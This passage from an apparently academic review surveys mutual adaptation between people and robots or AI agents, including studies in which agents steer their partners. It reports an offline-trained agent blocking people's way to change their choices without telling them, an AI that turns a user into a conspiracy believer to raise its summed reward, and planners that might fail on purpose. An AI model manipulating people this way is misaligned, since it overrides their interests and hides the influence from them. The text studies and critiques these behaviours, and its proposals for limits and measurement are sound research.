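A long test can hide what the original partners had learned about each other, because people start adapting to the new partner at once. If both people copy the robot's last choice and the test lasts ten rounds, the mismatched pairs lose only the first round. They average 9 and 5.4, and the interaction effect shrinks from 4 to 0.4. Shafti and colleagues gave people ten trials with each agent, and the difference was still visible, perhaps because tilting habits are harder to change than a choice between A and B.

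*Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams*, by Li, Ni and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, used both swaps and changing partners in a video game where two players attack a fortress. The bait draws the fortress's fire, which opens its shield, and the shooter fires through the gap. In a first experiment with people only, groups of two baits and two shooters changed partners halfway through. Some teams did well because both players were good, while in others the result depended on the pairing. Players who changed their style for a new partner tended to do better.

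The researchers then built an agent that adapts by choosing from a library of 13 bait policies and 11 shooter policies. They had trained or programmed these policies beforehand and recorded how well each bait did with each shooter. After each one-minute game, the agent finds the policy in the library that best predicts what the person did:

similarity = (1/T) Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the person's last T actions, and π is the policy being compared. If one policy gave each action a probability of 0.5 and another gave each 0.2, their scores are −0.69 and −1.61, so the first is the better match. The agent then plays the partner policy that worked best with the matched policy. The method seems to identify people well. In a test with fixed agents, teams did better the more closely the human shooter resembled the agent's best partner in the library, and this resemblance explained about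 70% of the variation in performance between teams.

In the main experiment, people played 15 games with one of three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Can the person get used to it? | Does it adapt to the person? |
|---|---|---|
| **Random** (new policy every game) | Hardly | No |
| **Fixed** (one policy throughout) | Yes | No |
| **Adaptive** (chosen to suit the person) | Yes | Yes |

General practice at the game should help all three groups equally. A difference between the fixed and random groups therefore suggests that people got used to a partner, and a difference between the adaptive and fixed groups suggests that the agent's adaptation had an effect.

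In a study of 42 people playing the shooter, teams with the adaptive agent scored 42.3% more than teams with the random agent (p = 0.008). They did not score significantly more than teams with the fixed agent overall (p = 0.12), but they were significantly ahead in games 6 to 8, before the fixed-agent teams caught up. Li and colleagues conclude that people can learn to compensate even for a badly matched partner, and that the agent's adaptation mainly helps the team play well sooner.

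For the 29 people who played bait, the kind of agent made no significant difference. The agent classed most of them as the same type, so it chose the same policy 90% of the time and had little chance to adapt. The paper's conclusion attributes the improvement to adaptive shooters, but in the results it appeared when adaptive baits worked with human shooters.

This design separates the sources better than the others do, though not perfectly. The researchers found the lead in games 6 to 8 when they compared different periods after finishing the main analysis, so that result needs repeating. The conclusion about people depends on the difference between the fixed agent and the random one, but the researchers report no separate test of that difference. A partner who changes every minute may also do harm by disrupting habits people already have, as well as preventing new ones. And the agent only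 selects policies. A robot still learning its policy, like the one with the tray, would be slower and less predictable, which might leave the person to do more of the adapting.

van Zoelen and colleagues suggest another baseline, in which the robot learns with a simulated partner who follows fixed rules. Whatever the robot learns there must come from the task, so any difference with a real partner points to that person. The same baseline would help with Biswas and colleagues' cooking study, where deliveries rose over time but either side could have been responsible, and with the tag study, where one robot learned from a succession of people.

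### How typical are these studies?

The review by Kumar and colleagues suggests that the field has other problems besides such controls. They searched three databases for work published before January 2024 and kept about 80 of the 373 records they found (their totals vary between 77 and 82). Reinforcement learning was the most common technique. Just over a quarter of the papers used it, and most of those were recent.

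Of 77 papers, 23 reported no participants and another 15 had fewer than ten, so about half offered little or no evidence about people. The average sample was about 20 people in work up to 2019 and about 32 afterwards. Kumar and colleagues considered the sample large enough to be significant in only eight papers. Many papers reported "effectiveness", "efficiency" or "accuracy" without making clear what was measured. In some, "accuracy" could mean how well the pair did the task or how well the algorithm made predictions. This makes results hard to compare or pool.

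The review included the tray game but excluded studies that focused on motor adaptation, so it may under-represent the research on physical collaboration that is most relevant to carrying a table.

Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, and the reviewers call for studies of how people and robots adapt over longer periods. The few exceptions include a month-long study of families with a social robot at home and a multi-year project in air cargo. By comparison, people trained with the tray robot for less than an hour, and those in the fortress experiment played for 15 minutes. On van Zoelen and colleagues' timescale, these sessions were long enough for co-adaptation but too short for co-learning, which takes hours to weeks. None of the experiments with the tray, the screws, the fires or the fortress tested the same pairs again later to see what either partner had retained.

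## When may a robot steer the person it works with?

A robot that maximises its reward over many rounds has a reason to change how an adaptive partner behaves. In the carrying game, the copier repeats the robot's last choice. Over 20 rounds, leading the copier to A earns 190 and staying with B earns 120, so the person also gains from the change if the payoffs are right.

Now suppose the person has a sore back, which makes A worth only 4 to them, but the robot's payoffs leave this out. The robot still leads them to A and earns 190, but the person gets 76 instead of 120. The robot's plan doesn't change because it plans without considering the person's own reward.

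Sagheb and colleagues' definition of influence has the same gap. Under this definition, a robot influences a person if it changes the person's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's reward, whether the person gains or loses. The planner that Ghose and colleagues built to reveal people's goals can help the person or work against them. In the cooking task described earlier, it lets the robot help sooner. In a game of hide-and-seek, it pushes the person towards places where their next move gives away their strategy, and the robot catches them sooner.

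In all these cases, the robot changes the person's behaviour but not what they want. A robot that also changes what the person wants is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether to judge it by their wishes before or after the change.

### When preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such changes. (Micah Carroll also led the 2019 cooking-game study.) Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

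(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S and A are the sets of states and the AI system's actions, as before. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward a person in cognitive state θ would give a step, even one that happens while they are in a different cognitive state.

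The latent strategies described earlier predict what a person will do, whereas a cognitive state determines how the person rates what the AI does. Ratings from different cognitive states can conflict. In the main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating by Bob as he is now** | 10 | −100 |
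| **Rating by Bob as a believer** | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows Bob the theories, he becomes a believer for the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original state. In his original state, Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, but once he believes them, he wants it always to show them. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

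Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 and showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead therefore turns Bob into a believer.

The same numbers also fit an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want the trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, but any rule that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. The same problem arises in the carrying game, where one person may come to prefer A because they understand the sensor and another because they are tired of arguing with the robot, yet both may give the same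 ratings.

### Whose judgement counts?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system that can change people's preferences and find a fault in each.

| Standard | What it counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Current preferences** | Each step, as the person judges it at the time | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| **Final preferences** | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Ignores everything the person objected to earlier |
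| **Initial preferences** | Every step, as the person would have judged it at the start | Can stop people changing their minds |
| **Natural preferences** | Each step, by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| **Current preferences, no influence** | As the first standard, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
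| **Next step only** | The immediate rating | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| **One privileged set** | Every step, by preferences someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose them |
| **Unambiguous improvement** | Every possible set of preferences must rate the AI at least as highly as its absence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Over ten steps, constant exposure to the theories scores a total of 800 under Bob's current preferences, compared with 100 for doing nothing. It scores 1,000 under his final preferences. Scoring by final preferences favours exposure even if there is only one step, because exposure turns Bob into a believer and only his preferences as a believer are then counted.

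Under his initial preferences it scores −1,000, which protects him. But if Bob were already a believer when the system arrived, a system using this standard would keep him one, and would pull him back if he changed his mind. Using this standard can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition gets him to write and keeps him writing, even after he comes to hate it.

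Some of the methods described earlier implicitly use these standards. Carroll and colleagues class TAMER under current preferences. They class Christiano and colleagues' learning from comparisons under final preferences, because people compare clips after the behaviour has happened. Carroll and colleagues also note that a system that learns a reward model once and then optimises it may be serving initial preferences.

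The last standard in the table is one of two that Carroll and colleagues propose themselves. In the carrying game, suppose the alternative to steering is choosing B for 20 rounds, which is worth 120 in total. A person who doesn't know about the sensor thinks A is worth 4, so leading them to A is worth only 76 by their present judgement. The standard forbids steering them there, even though they would later rate A at 10. If they had thought A was worth 6.5 and chosen B out of habit, leading them to A would be worth 123.5 by their present judgement, and the standard would allow it.

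The result also depends on what counts as the robot's absence. If the robot does nothing, the table stays on the floor and the person earns 0. Leading the person to A then passes the test under every set of preferences, including those of the person with the sore back. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice and advise more caution where defining it is especially hard.

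They also doubt that a change in belief alone should count as a change in what someone wants. A designer could judge each step by what the person would think of it if their beliefs were correct. A person with a healthy back would then value A at 10 from the start, and the robot could lead them to A. But someone has to decide which beliefs are correct, and in the carrying game that is the designer who wrote the payoffs.

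### Learning to steer from recordings

In one case, Carroll and colleagues imagine a player in the Overcooked kitchen who at first enjoys only delivering plates, but comes to enjoy whatever they do most. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who enjoys handling onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximised the player's current enjoyment would block the plates until the player turned to onions. A robot that served the player's initial preferences would stop them from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would raise the score.

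In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023), a trained agent blocked people's way. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions out, so the algorithm lowers its value estimates for actions that the recordings do not support.

The first experiment used 25 recordings of two people cooking together. In five of them, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients to counters, without the other player knowing. The researchers then changed the scoring. In one kitchen, a soup earned double if the agent's human partner delivered it. In another, a soup earned double if it contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with the trained agents, for a total of 30 games per kitchen and method. The offline agent scored higher on average than both the agents that imitated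 the recordings and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

In the first kitchen, the agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner, who dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had done this deliberately. Some players had put down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be close. From these recordings, the algorithm learned to assign a high value to having a plate near the partner, and therefore to putting one there.

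In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 20 games in each of two kitchens where players could get in each other's way. Tomato soups earned double, and only one player knew this. The agent learned to estimate its partner's latent strategy from the last few steps. If the partner seemed to be heading for onions, the agent blocked them until they turned to the tomatoes. With people, it scored higher than the other methods, including an offline version of LILI. With a scripted partner that always fetched onions, all the methods scored about the same, which suggests that the agent's advantage came from changing what people did.

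Hong and colleagues also report that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence, because games start with empty pots and scores would rise somewhat anyway. The study is small, but it shows that an agent can find ways to steer people that appear in none of its human examples. It also shows that people may know little about how they are being steered, since the agent never told them that tomatoes were worth more.

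### Arguments for and against

One argument for steering is that the robot may know something the person does not. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the examples of a person guiding a robot arm into an unstable grasp or stacking a heavy object on a fragile one. A robot that simply obeys will help cause the failure. But this argument supports telling the person before pushing them, and in the table experiment a spoken request worked better than pushing. The argument for pushing is stronger where speech is impractical.

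A second argument is that teaching also steers people, and most people approve of it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points out that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-regulation, and that public health services try to change people's preferences about smoking. However, pupils and patients usually know that someone is trying to change them, and can ask why. The health cases also rest on a judgement that addiction or misinformation has distorted what people want, which is not true of a worker who prefers B because of a sore back.

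Every robot influences the people it works with, even when its designers don't intend it to. Sagheb and colleagues note that a self-driving car that always yields may teach other drivers to be aggressive, and in the hallway experiment, people refused to yield because the robot had yielded before. Designers are therefore responsible for side effects, but that doesn't make deliberate steering equally acceptable. A planner that searches for ways to influence people will use whatever works, such as standing in someone's way or failing on purpose.

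The objection with the most serious consequences is that the robot's objective may be wrong. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" for this reason and recommend giving agents a proper sense of uncertainty. Uncertainty alone may not be enough. Suppose the robot tries to maximise the person's reward and thinks there is a 30% chance that they have a sore back. Leading a copier to A is then worth 0.7 × 190 + 0.3 × 76, or about 156, which is more than 120. The robot would steer unless it thought a sore back was more than about 61% likely. Uncertainty helps much more if it leads the robot to ask the person.

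Steering can also deprive people of a say in how they work. Even when a person insists, Nikolaidis and colleagues' planners give way only if the payoffs make it worthwhile, so the person's say depends on payoffs that someone else chose. This weakens the usual defense of steering, which is that people can insist.

Finally, people may not notice the influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which covers robots that tailor their behaviour to each user, distinguishes two kinds of manipulation. Intentional manipulation begins when designers set goals such as engagement or compliance, while unintentional manipulation emerges as the robot models a person and interacts with them. The paper does not treat manipulation as always unethical, but it warns that the influence can accumulate over long use and is especially hard to evaluate. Disclosure is the natural remedy, though a general notice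 achieves little. The warning in the bottle experiment, for example, did not specify which bottle the robot was aiming for or why.

### A coach that aims at independence

Coaching is a useful test because the purpose is to change the person. The drone-racing coach of Wang and colleagues and its learner have different rewards. The learner wants to fly well now and is happy to accept help. The coach's reward is how well the learner would do from this point on if the coach left:

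coach's reward = E[ Σ γᵏ · r_task ], with no further help

The coach shares control by mixing an expert's command with the learner's:

executed command = λ · expert + (1 − λ) · learner

If the expert would turn at 1.0 and the learner at 0.2, λ = 0.5 gives 0.6. The coach chooses λ from moment to moment and sometimes lowers it so that the learner makes a mistake and learns from it. Predicting solo performance at every step would take too much computation, so during training the coach's reward is the rise in the simulated learner's skill. Wang and colleagues prove that, if higher skill never makes solo performance worse, a coach that is more likely than another to raise skill at every level does at least as well as the other on the original measure.

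People who trained with this coach had 3.5 fewer failures per lap afterwards, compared with 2.0 fewer with a coach that withdrew help on a fixed schedule and 1.1 fewer with a copilot that only prevented errors. Each group had 11 people. The improvement with the new coach was clearly significant, but its advantage over the other two was not (p between 0.09 and 0.16). The study tested people at the end of the same session, so it does not show how long the skill lasts. People also rated this coach as less intrusive than the others, so a system can withhold help without seeming to take over.

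This steers against the learner's current preferences, since the learner would often accept more help. It is easier to defend than blocking someone's way to the onions, because the learner knows there is a coach and came to practise. The coach also cannot raise its score by making the learner dependent on it. A table-carrying robot could use a similar score, based on how well the person would choose with a new partner. The robot would score well for explaining the sensor but get nothing for leading a copier to A, because the copier starts with B again next time.

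The measure does not show whether the person wants a lesson. Someone who just needs a table moved may reasonably prefer a robot that helps to one that teaches. Mistakes also do less harm in a drone simulator than when moving a heavy table.

### Limits on influence

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit steering. One is the penalty for disagreement in Nikolaidis and colleagues' arm study, but this penalty is lower when the robot's intentions are unclear. It depends on how likely the person is to think the robot is pursuing a different goal, so a clear move towards the other bottle carries a penalty of 0.32, while a forward move that fits both bottles equally carries 0.16. In simulation, even people who never adapted sometimes ended up with the robot's choice. They had begun by moving straight ahead, and by the time the robot inferred that they were stubborn, it was so close to its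 preferred bottle that it carried on.

A limit could instead apply to changes in the person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran want these changes to be bounded against manipulation, well grounded in evidence and endorsed by the person on reflection. A designer might cap how far the preferences move relative to a baseline, but a cap alone would not distinguish good reasons for a change from bad ones. One sentence about the sensor can move a person from B to A at once and break the cap, while weeks of gentle pressure might stay within it. The person's endorsement is a better test, but it is harder to measure, and the robot may have influenced that too.

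*Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* has the robot adapt to the person before trying to steer them. In its demonstration, a person and a robot arm take turns placing or removing blocks on a three-by-three grid. The robot has to keep returning to arrangements in which at least four cells are full and no two full cells are adjacent, while the person privately wants to fill a diagonal. The robot keeps a compact description of many strategies that would work and chooses one compatible with what the person is doing. If the person keeps blocking all of them, the robot openly asks for a particular change, such as removing the middle block. It is guaranteed to complete its task if the person eventually agrees.

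This is the most respectful of the proposed limits because a person can refuse an open request more easily than a push. But the robot's task is either satisfied or not. If the task is to get tables out of the room, way B satisfies it, so the robot would always follow the person to B and never mention the sensor. The designer would have to give the robot a reason to speak up when the pair could do better.

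### Measuring influence

Any limit on influence needs a way to detect it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, use transfer entropy, which measures how much a robot's past actions help to predict what the person does next:

transfer entropy = uncertainty without the robot's past actions − uncertainty with them

Jiang and colleagues collected about 15 minutes of data from six people talking to an operator through a remote-controlled robot. To measure the robot's influence, they predicted the distance between person and robot with and without part of the robot's recent movements. People stepped back when the robot finished moving forwards and followed as soon as it began to move away. Turning on the spot had little effect. The researchers suggest that robots could eventually use such measurements when choosing their actions.

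The method detects reactions within two seconds, while the changes that matter in mutual adaptation may take weeks. It can also miss influence that stays constant. If the robot in the carrying game chooses A or B by coin toss, knowing its last choice removes all uncertainty about the copier's next one, so the transfer entropy is one bit. If the robot always chooses A, its past choices add no information and the transfer entropy is zero, even though the robot still determines what the copier chooses.

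Sagheb and colleagues mention other measures, including whether the person behaves differently when the robot is absent. In the table task, researchers could pair the person with a new partner who has no preference between A and B, see which one the person chooses, and ask why.
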